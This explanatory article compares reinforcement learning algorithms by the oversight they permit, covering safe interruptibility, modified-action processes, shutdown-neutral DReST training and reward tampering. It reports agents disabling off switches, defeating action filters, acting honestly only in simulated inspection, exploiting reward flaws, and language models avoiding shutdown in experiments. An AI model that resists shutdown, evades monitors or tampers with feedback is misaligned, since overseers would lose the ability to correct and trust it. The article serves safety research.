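# How the choice of learning algorithm limits which alignment interventions are possible

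## Four kinds of learning algorithm and what each lets an overseer do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that it tends to score higher in future. Developers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and, since about 2019, language models. An alignment intervention is anything people do to shape or check what such a system learns, such as scoring its outputs, penalising some of them, interrupting it, inspecting its internal estimates or filtering its training data. The learning algorithm limits which of these are available. Nobody can inspect an estimate that the algorithm never computes, and a penalty has no effect unless the algorithm uses it to update the system.

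The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) first divides reinforcement learning algorithms into model-based methods, which use a model of the environment, and model-free methods. It then splits the model-free methods into two families. Value-based methods learn to predict future reward and derive their behaviour from those predictions. Policy optimisation methods, which in practice are mostly policy gradients, represent the behaviour explicitly and adjust it. Work on language models has since added a fourth family, direct preference methods, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers.

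### State, action, reward, return and policy

A small example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length technical overview, introduces the vocabulary. A vertical corridor has three cells: S1 at the top, S2 in the middle, and S3 at the bottom. There is a dead end above S1 and a goal below S3, and reaching either ends the walk. The agent is the program that moves through the corridor. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are up and down. The reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

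The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a straight walk down from S1 has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so stepping down from S3 is worth 1 and every other move is worth 0.

Language models fit this vocabulary with some adjustment. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, which makes the model the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that training on human preferences usually simplifies this further by treating the whole answer as one action with one reward and taking the next prompt from a dataset, whatever the model wrote. Discounting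 then has little purpose, so developers set γ to 1.

### Value-based methods

A value-based method stores Q(s, a), a prediction of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. It keeps no separate policy. The agent looks up the estimates for its current state and takes the action with the highest one, apart from an occasional random move that keeps it trying alternatives. After each move from s to a new state s′ with reward r, the Q-learning algorithm changes one estimate:

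Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the step size, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate of the return (the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state) and the old estimate.

Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 0, with η = 1 and γ = 0.9. The first walk to reach the goal sets Q(S3, down) to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. On the second walk, the agent steps from S2 into S3, and Q(S2, down) becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, Q(S1, down) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The effect of the reward spreads backwards from the goal to earlier states, and after a fourth walk with some detours, Q(S2, up) is 0.73. Large problems need a neural network instead of a table, as in the Deep Q-Network that learned to play Atari games from screen images, but the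 update has the same form.

Sarsa is similar to Q-learning, but it replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. If the agent steps down from S1 and then goes back up from S2 as a random experiment, Q-learning still moves Q(S1, down) towards 0.81, while Sarsa moves it towards 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.66. Sarsa therefore estimates what the agent's own behaviour earns, including its experiments, rather than what the best available behaviour would earn.

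### Policy-gradient methods

A policy-gradient method stores the policy, usually as a neural network with parameters θ. It samples an action, scores the outcome, and makes the update

θ ← θ + α × score × ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size and π(a | s) is the probability of the action. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. A positive score moves them that way, and a negative score moves them the opposite way.

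Suppose a policy has one adjustable number for each action in S2, and each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. Up and down start out equally likely. The agent goes down twice and reaches the goal, for a return of 0.9 from S2. With α = 1, the update adds 0.45 to the number for down and subtracts 0.45 from the number for up, which raises the probability of going down from 50% to 71%. A walk that ends in the dead end has a return of 0, so it produces no update. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, from each return. With a baseline of 0.5, the failed walk gets −0.5, and the update makes its actions less likely. Lambert shows that a baseline that depends only on the state makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

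REINFORCE is the plain version of this. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a critic, a learned estimate V(s) of the return from each state. In language-model training, the critic is normally another copy of the model that outputs a predicted score at every token, so some tokens in an answer can do better than predicted and others worse. The update uses the difference between outcome and prediction, called the advantage, as its score. PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. It tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and stops rewarding further movement in the favoured direction once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1.

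Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, keeps the ratio and drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Developers save the memory a critic would use and avoid having to train one, for which Lambert finds no established best practice. But without a critic, they have no running prediction of how well an answer is going.

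### Model-based methods

A model-based method uses a model, either learned or supplied by its designers, of which state and reward follow each action. It chooses actions by working out their results in that model. In the corridor, the model might be a table with entries such as "down from S2 leads to S3", and each observed move fills in one entry. Once the table is full, the agent can compute in S1 that down, down, down is worth 0.81 and that up is worth 0, even if it has never walked the whole corridor in a single run. Where experiments are slow or expensive, as in robotics, the main attraction of model-based methods is that they need less real experience.

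*Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to use the model to choose actions. Lookahead search simulates several courses of action before each move and picks the best. The other way is to compute a policy or a set of values from the model ahead of time and act on those. In both cases the algorithm usually alternates between improving the model and using it, because a partly trained agent reaches states that a random one would miss. Only lookahead search produces a plan that an overseer could inspect before the agent carries it out.

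### Reward models, the KL penalty and training on preference pairs

The corridor has a rule for its reward. "A helpful and honest answer" has none, and so developers collect comparisons instead. People, or increasingly other language models, see two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. A reward model is a separate network that learns to score answers in agreement with those choices. The standard version assumes that

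P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training raises the probability of the recorded choices. Only differences between scores matter, and adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that optimises hard against it will find outputs that score well and that people dislike. To restrain this, developers add a KL penalty. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and maximise

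average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is under the policy than under the reference, averaged over the policy's own outputs. With β = 0.05, an answer that is 100 times more likely under the policy than under the reference incurs a penalty of 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points of reward. PPO implementations typically subtract this penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO's standard form puts it into the training objective as a separate term. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off. They reward verifiably correct answers, which doesn't require a reward model.

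Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons but skips both the reward model and the sampling. For each pair, it subtracts the rejected answer's log-probability from the chosen answer's under the policy, subtracts the same gap under the reference model, and multiplies by β. The loss is −log σ of the result, which falls as the policy's gap grows. Suppose the reference assigns log-probabilities of −20 to the chosen answer and −18 to the rejected one. At the start the policy equals the reference, so the result is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the two log-probabilities to −21 and −29, the gap goes from −2 to 8. With β = 0.1, the result is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Both answers have become less likely, the rejected one more so, which Lambert describes as a common outcome of DPO. DPO adjusts an implicit reward for each answer, which is β times the change in the answer's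 log-probability since training began.

### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

Algorithms also differ in whose behaviour they learn from. On-policy learning uses the current policy's own outputs. Off-policy learning uses outputs from other sources, such as demonstrations by people, text from another model, or the agent's own older attempts. Sarsa, REINFORCE and PPO are on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent did, so it can learn from a replay buffer, a store of past moves that the algorithm samples repeatedly. A learned world model can also use experience from any source.

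Zhao and colleagues distinguish offline learning from off-policy learning. Learning is offline when the dataset is fixed before training begins and online when training keeps collecting new data. DPO in its usual form is both off-policy and offline, while Q-learning with a replay buffer is off-policy and online.

For language models, the boundary between on-policy and off-policy learning has blurred. GRPO and PPO are derived as on-policy algorithms, but long answers are slow to generate, so developers run generation and training on separate machines. The answers then come from a version of the model a few updates old, and the probability ratio corrects for the mismatch.

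### Which methods train current language models

Most training recipes combine several of these algorithms. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical components, and describes GRPO as a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from late 2024, used about a million examples for imitation, about a million preference pairs, and then only about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers for reinforcement learning. The following year, DeepSeek's R1 put more weight on reinforcement learning, using GRPO. According to Lambert, several comparisons have found policy-gradient methods slightly better than DPO, but DPO remains widely used because it is simple and quick to iterate on.

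The newest training recipes add a step that belongs to none of the four families. The developers of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra first made heavy use of reinforcement learning to train specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for each of the others. They then combined the specialists' skills in a single student model by training it to match the specialists on text that the student generates. A penalty applied while training a specialist therefore affects the final model only through the specialist's behaviour, which the student learns to match.

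None of the training recipes Lambert describes includes Q-learning or planning with a learned world model. However, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude have not published full details of their training, so statements about "current models" are based mainly on open models.

### Where people can intervene

An overseer can act on a learning system at five points: the data, the reward, the executed action, the value estimate and the plan. The system's own actions may also corrupt the process at these points, which safety researchers call tampering. The table shows what an overseer can do at each point with each family of algorithms.

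| Point | Policy gradient | Value-based | Model-based | Direct preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Prompts and fresh samples | Any recorded experience | Any recorded experience | Preference pairs |
| Reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, for real and simulated moves | No, only the labels |
| Executed action | Yes, while sampling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value estimate | With a critic (PPO), not without (GRPO) | Yes | If the planner uses one | No |
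| Plan | No | No | Yes, with search at the moment of action | No |

An overseer can filter the training data for any of these algorithms, but the algorithms differ in when the data are created. An overseer can read an entire DPO dataset before training starts, delete pairs and add new ones. Under GRPO, the model writes the answers during training, so the overseer can only choose the prompts and discard samples along the way. Adding human-written answers is a poor fit for GRPO because the update assumes that a recent version of the policy sampled the text. The advantage of on-policy data is that they contain the current model's mistakes, which may be missing from a fixed dataset.

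An overseer can change the reward only if the update uses a numerical reward. A policy-gradient method needs only that number, which can come from a person, a program or a reward model. (Some methods for image generators also use the reward gradient, the derivative of the reward with respect to the output, so their reward must be differentiable.) DPO doesn't use a numerical reward, so an overseer who wants to take half a point off flattering answers can relabel or remove pairs but cannot apply that exact penalty. PPO can apply a penalty to the specific sentence that incurred it. GRPO in its basic form spreads the penalty over the whole answer, though a variant lets developers score the reasoning step by step.

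An overseer can override an action only if the policy acts during training and there is time to intervene before the action takes effect. Robots offer many chances to do this, as do language models that run code or browse the web during training, because the overseer can block a command. When a model answers single questions, there is little to override except the answer itself, and DPO executes no actions during training. Where overriding is possible, the designers must still decide whether the update uses the action the policy chose or the one that took place.

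An overseer can inspect value estimates in any algorithm that computes them, but algorithms use them differently. A Q-learning agent uses the estimates to choose its actions. If an overseer lowers Q(S2, down) by hand from 0.9 to 0.5, the agent's next move from S2 is up, which has an estimate of 0.73. In PPO, the critic estimates value only to help train the policy. The trained policy runs without the critic, so editing the critic after training has no effect on behaviour.

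In the table, a plan is a sequence of simulated actions and predicted states that determines the next action. An overseer who can read the plan may veto it before the system acts. Language models often write out what looks like a plan before they answer, and people can read and score that text. In GRPO, this text is just part of the sampled output. No planner has compared alternatives to choose the answer, so the text may or may not describe how the model reaches it.

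A "No" in the table means that the intervention is impossible because the object it would act on is missing. An intervention can also be possible under two algorithms but have different effects. For example, two developers could both record that they applied a one-point penalty to every answer. In GRPO, the penalty also lowers the group mean by one point, so every advantage stays the same and the penalty has no effect. In REINFORCE with a fixed baseline, the same penalty lowers every score and pushes the policy away from whatever it sampled.

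When an intervention is impossible with an algorithm as developers run it, they can sometimes make it possible by adding the missing component. Online variants of DPO sample new answers from the current model during training, and one of them, Discriminator-Guided DPO, uses a reward model to label the new pairs. The overseer can then correct the reward model during training, but developers need the infrastructure that DPO had made unnecessary. Fitting a critic to a GRPO-trained model after training helps less, because the critic would predict how well the model's answers will score but would have played no part in shaping the policy.

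## Overriding an agent's actions under Q-learning, Sarsa and evolution strategies

Overriding a learning agent also changes the experience it learns from. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It often rains, and on half of the robot's trips outside a person has to shut it down and carry it back in. Those trips earn nothing, which lowers the average for outdoor trips to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important. A robot that can reach its own off switch may learn to disable it.

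Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training have no lasting effect on what it learns. The agent should end up with the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's actions, not as an event in the world. After someone presses the interruption button, the agent follows a fixed policy, such as standing still. The training record then shows that the agent stood still and what happened next.

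Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. Their counterexample has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can collect a reward of 0.9 and stay, or collect 1 and move to the second state, where a supervisor may force it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the supervisor intervenes at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. Orseau and Armstrong also proposed a fix, Safe Sarsa, whose update draws the next action from the agent's own policy even when the supervisor has forced a different one.

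### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes an experiment on this problem. An agent on a small grid loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal at the end of a narrow corridor. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can disable this mechanism by taking a few extra steps to press a button off the direct path. Pressing the button earns the most reward on average, but a safely interruptible agent would not press it.

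Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps. Rainbow is an improved version of the Deep Q-Network, and A2C is a policy-gradient method with a critic, like PPO. Only A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow's result depended on which action was recorded for its updates. The interruption replaced the agent's move left with a move up, and the update had to use "up", the action that took place. The researchers had to change their code to ensure this.

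Both papers attributed the difference to whether the algorithm learns off-policy. Q-learning does, so it can ignore the interruptions, while Sarsa and policy-gradient methods are on-policy and learn from them. On this account, overrides will affect what an on-policy algorithm learns unless someone modifies the algorithm.

### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested this account with a more general model. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent carries out whatever action its policy selects. A modified-action decision process drops that assumption and adds a function

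P(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, including what it would do in other states. It can therefore describe a supervisor who blocks dangerous moves, one who inspects the policy network before letting the agent proceed, or a broken motor that turns one movement into another. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the behaviour that results from the overrides the empirical policy.

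In an ordinary decision process, several definitions of the best policy give the same answer. Once overrides are possible, they can disagree. Langlois and Everitt compare four of them:

- **Reward maximisation** selects the policy that earns the highest average return with the overrides in force. Evolution strategies pursue this objective. They try out many altered copies of a policy, measure the total reward of each, and move towards the better ones.
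- **Bellman optimality** requires Q(s, a) to equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning pursues this objective.
- **Virtual policy value** replaces the best next action with one drawn from the policy π. This gives an algorithm called Virtual Sarsa, whose update is the same as Safe Sarsa's.
- **Empirical policy value** uses the next action that takes place, after any override. This is Sarsa in its usual form, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa.

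The override function doesn't appear in the equations for Bellman optimality or virtual policy value, so their solutions are the same as they would be without overrides. Overrides still affect which experiences the agent collects, but each experience correctly shows what the executed action led to.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent might evade an override. It can move to states where overrides interfere less, for example by disabling a switch, or it can change its policy so that it doesn't trigger the override, for example by appearing harmless to an inspector. Evolution strategies give the agent an incentive to do both. Empirical Sarsa gives it only the first incentive, because the algorithm's estimates account for future overrides but not for an override to the current action. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa give it neither. The second kind of evasion had already occurred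 in an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, where an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

### A worked example with two routes

Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 10 by two routes. On the direct route, it comes to a doorway and chooses "go", but half the time a supervisor replaces "go" with "stop", which ends the run with no reward. The other route is a detour that disables the supervisor's override switch but subtracts 2 from the reward. There is no discounting.

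For the doorway, the agent's table has one entry for "go" and one for "stop". Whenever the agent does go, it gets the prize, so the "go" entry settles at 10. When the supervisor intervenes, the agent updates the "stop" entry, which settles at 0. Q-learning values the direct route by the higher entry, 10. Virtual Sarsa uses the entry for the action the policy selects, which is "go" once the agent has stopped experimenting, so it also arrives at 10. Empirical Sarsa uses the entry for the action that takes place, which is "go" half the time and "stop" half the time, so it arrives at 5 on average. Evolution strategies use no table, but a policy that takes the direct route also earns 5 on average.

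| Algorithm | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 8 | Direct |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 8 | Direct |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | 8 | Disable the switch |
| Evolution strategies | 5 | 8 | Disable the switch |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the switch working, so they earn an average reward of 5 per run when they could have earned 8. But if the recorded action is "go" even when the supervisor stopped the agent, the entry for "go" falls to 5, and Q-learning takes the detour as well.

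Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to the off-policy account. It is on-policy, because its updates draw the next action from the current policy, but its values match those of Q-learning. The effect of an override on the learned values depends on whether the update estimates future return using the action the policy would choose or the action taken after the override. For many algorithms this distinction coincides with the one between off-policy and on-policy learning, which is probably why the off-policy account seemed to work.

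### The simulation, off-switch and whisky tests

Langlois and Everitt then trained the four algorithms in a small environment with three states. In the first state, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and the exploit earns 1 point more in each. The agent loses 3 points if it aborts anywhere. When the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task.

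Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The table shows each algorithm's policy, the policy's average reward calculated from the rules of the environment, and the results of two further tests.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
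| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents started with the honest policy because of how the program broke ties between equal estimates. They then learned a policy that earned less, in which they chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and had to abort. The Empirical Sarsa agent predicted that the supervisor would stop it in reality, so it chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. It never learned that the supervisor would have left it alone if it had behaved honestly in simulation.

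The evolution strategy learned a policy that completed the task honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned more than the 1.8 of a fully honest policy. It needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms, but no information about how the supervisor worked. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they exploit the flaw openly, which shows the overseer that the reward is faulty.

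Langlois and Everitt ran the off-switch test in a slightly altered version of the 2017 environment. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Virtual Sarsa was less stable than it appears in the table, as individual runs fluctuated between strategies during training. They attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in this environment.

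The whisky test, also from Leike and colleagues, is a simple model of an agent that damages itself. On its way to a goal worth 50 points, the agent can pick up a flask of whisky for an extra 5. After drinking, it moves at random most of the time and has trouble reaching the goal. In Langlois and Everitt's version, the whisky replaces 90% of the agent's later actions with random ones, mostly in the wrong direction. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, because these algorithms make their estimates as if the agent will carry out its chosen actions afterwards. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy walked around it.

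No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both tests. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage that changes its actions, because the two have the same mathematical form. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers could separate them by choosing which action to record. If they record the executed action when a supervisor intervenes, Q-learning ignores the intervention. If they record the intended action after the agent drinks the whisky, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and should learn to avoid the flask. Langlois and Everitt did not test this approach, which also requires designers to know in advance which changes are supervision and which are damage. It fails when the override depends on the policy's behaviour elsewhere, as in the simulation test.

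Small implementation choices can have a similar effect. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several steps before using an estimate of later rewards. Leike and colleagues report that with three steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the random actions entered its updates directly. They set the number of steps to one to keep the algorithm fully off-policy. A developer who raised this number to speed up learning could unintentionally make an agent sensitive to overrides.

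### Limits of the proofs

The convergence proofs apply to agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action in a table. They also require the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever, and overrides can prevent this. If a supervisor always blocks an action, the agent never learns what it leads to, and its estimate stays at its initial value. Langlois and Everitt also construct an example in which Empirical Sarsa has nothing to converge to, because no policy is consistent with its own estimates.

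Orseau and Armstrong deal with the exploration problem by letting some interruptions fail. In one of their schedules, the probability that an interruption takes effect at step t is 1 − c/ln(t), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. This is acceptable for a box-sorting robot, but less so when the override is meant to prevent an accident. The Rainbow result suggests that the proofs' conclusion can hold for a neural network too, though only on a small grid where mistakes do no harm.

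The guarantee can also fail when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is so close behind that braking might cause a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car may learn to follow so closely that Adam can't brake safely. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm doesn't prevent this, because Bob's car still learns from Adam's interruptions.

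El Mhamdi and colleagues found that Q-learning keeps a version of the guarantee if every agent can observe every other agent's actions. If each agent sees only its own actions, the guarantee fails even in a game with a single state. Detecting interruptions and removing the affected experiences from the agents' training data can restore it.

### Why policy-gradient methods respond to overrides

Policy-gradient methods, which train most current language models, score an action by the return that followed it. In the two-route example, choosing the direct route leads to an average return of 5, and choosing the detour leads to 8. The update makes the detour more likely, whichever action the record shows at the doorway. A critic doesn't change this, because it learns to predict the same returns. The A2C agent that pressed the button, for example, was trained with a critic. A language model that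 runs commands during training would have the same incentive if blocked commands lowered its score. It might learn to stop attempting them, or to write them so that the filter misses them.

Policy gradients, however, don't respond to overrides as reliably as evolution strategies do. In a further experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave agents three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The override inverted the policy's preferences, so the less probability the policy gave an option, the more often it occurred. The evolution strategy adapted by putting most of its probability on the worst option, and received an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa put all their probability on the best option and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the two better options and averaged −0.54, less than the algorithms that didn't adapt to the override. Langlois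 and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

Discarding the interrupted runs is one possible remedy, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that it can introduce its own bias. In the two-route example, half of the direct runs are discarded and the rest earn 10 each. Under plain REINFORCE, an attempt at the direct route therefore contributes 5 on average and a detour contributes 8, so the agent still learns to disable the switch. With a fixed baseline of 7, they contribute 1.5 and 1, and the agent learns to take the direct route. A baseline normally leaves the average update unchanged, but not when the runs have been filtered by outcome.

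Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods could be made safely interruptible. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, state that safe interruptibility does not work with policy gradients. They add that a Q-learning agent may still generalise badly and resist shutdown once it is in use, even though safe interruptibility ensures that training never rewards it for avoiding shutdown.

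### Training policy-gradient agents to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley and colleagues change the reward instead of the update. They want an agent with no preference about when it is shut down. It should prefer some runs to others of the same length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths. In their definition, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

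The reward function that trains this behaviour is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small grid many times in a row. It collects coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant below 1, n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has delayed shutdown in each of its first ten runs. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.59, and a short one by 1.69. The agent has no memory of earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as it can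 in the time available.

Standard value-based methods cannot learn such a policy, because they always pick the action with the highest estimate. Converting the estimates into probabilities doesn't solve the problem, since bad moves would keep a noticeable probability too. This way of achieving neutrality therefore works with policy gradients but not with ordinary Q-learning, the opposite of the pattern for safe interruptibility. A team that wants an agent to accept shutdown has to choose an intervention that works with the agent's learning algorithm.

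The first experiments used a tabular form of REINFORCE. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended them to neural networks trained with PPO and A2C on almost a thousand grids, and tested the agents on 200 others. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. For this they used RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that compares several answers to the same prompt. The table compares agents trained on an ordinary reward with agents trained on DReST. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is 1 when the agent chooses evenly between two lengths and 0 when it always chooses the same one.

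| Algorithm | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, one grid | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| RLOO, new prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Training with PPO and A2C worked under the DReST reward, although there was reason to expect trouble. The reward for an action depends on earlier runs that the agent can't observe, so the critic has to predict a value that keeps changing. The DReST agents collected less than the ordinary agents on the training grids but more on the new grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the randomness reduced overfitting.

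An agent that chooses randomly between long and short runs in a toy grid might not accept shutdown, because it might also choose randomly between obeying a shutdown order and resisting it. Thornley and colleagues reply that outside a grid, actions rarely fix the length of a run and only shift the probabilities, and that resisting usually means giving something up. An agent with no preference between two lengths would have no reason to give something up to make one of them more likely, just as a person who decides by tossing a coin would have no reason to pay to have the coin weighted.

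Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, turns this argument into a proof, given some further assumptions about how the agent chooses. The resulting agent adds up how well an option does at each possible length, without weighting the lengths by their probability. Suppose the switch in the two-route example still works 1% of the time after the detour, so both routes can end in a stop or in the prize. With rewards as the measure, the direct route scores 0 + 10 = 10 and the detour scores −2 + 8 = 6. The agent takes the direct route, as Q-learning would, but for a different reason. It represents the possibility that the supervisor will stop it, but won't give up reward to change the probability of being stopped.

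The experiments support this only in part. Cullen and colleagues gave their language model 100 prompts in which it could gain more reward by influencing a human overseer, at the expense of oversight. It chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time when trained on the ordinary reward and 47% of the time when trained with DReST. That is a large reduction, but 47% is close to the rate expected from a model that had learned to choose between any two options with equal probability.

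A revised version of the paper has a better test. Cullen and colleagues trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and let them choose whether to give something up to influence when shutdown occurs. According to the revised paper, DReST roughly halved the average probability of doing so. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's dropped to 0.23 from 0.42. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. These figures are hard to explain by coin-tossing alone. But a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown, and these models still did so about a quarter of the time.

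### The cost of neutrality, and shutdown in current language models

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality sacrifices too much performance. Suppose a short run offers coins worth 1 and a longer run offers coins worth 100. An ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects 100. A neutral agent delays it half the time and averages 50.5. It still scores a perfect 1 for usefulness, because that measure compares each run only with others of the same length. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable.

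Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday sense. They rely on Thornley's argument that in realistic settings a neutral agent acts like someone who can't influence the date of their own death and makes good use of whatever time they have. Nobody has yet tested this in an environment where extra time is valuable and its length is uncertain. Until someone does, the high usefulness scores are weak evidence that neutrality does little to reduce everyday usefulness.

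Thorstad also questions how much such training is needed. In the most comprehensive experiment he reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied when the instruction explained how to shut down.

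Writing clearer instructions is much easier than designing a new reward function, and it mostly worked for these models. Proposals like DReST are meant for a different case, in which an agent understands the instruction but has goals that conflict with it. The experiments with already trained models also can't show where the resistance came from. All of these models had been through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded finishing the work, but none of the experiments varied the training algorithm or how training handled interruptions.

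## Feedback that the agent can corrupt

The agents in the shutdown experiments could disable a switch, but they could not change their own scores, because no move inside the grid could affect the program that calculated the reward. Reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can never tamper with this calculation. In practice, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, a person's rating or a scoring program's output sits in a computer's memory until the training procedure reads it. An agent that can run code on that computer may be able to change the number.

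Tampering means raising the recorded feedback by interfering with how people or programs produce, store or read it. The tampering surface is everything in a training set-up that the system's actions can change and that in turn affects its learning or planning. This can include people. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user becomes easier to satisfy and the ratings go up.

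### Tampering and badly written rewards

Suppose developers reward a coding agent for passing a set of tests. If the tests cover only three inputs, the agent can write a program that recognises those inputs and prints the expected answers. The program does pass, so the score is accurate, but the developers chose a poor thing to measure. If the agent instead edits the file that holds the results, the score no longer depends on the tests. Only editing the file counts as tampering, and better tests would not prevent it, although they would stop the memorising.

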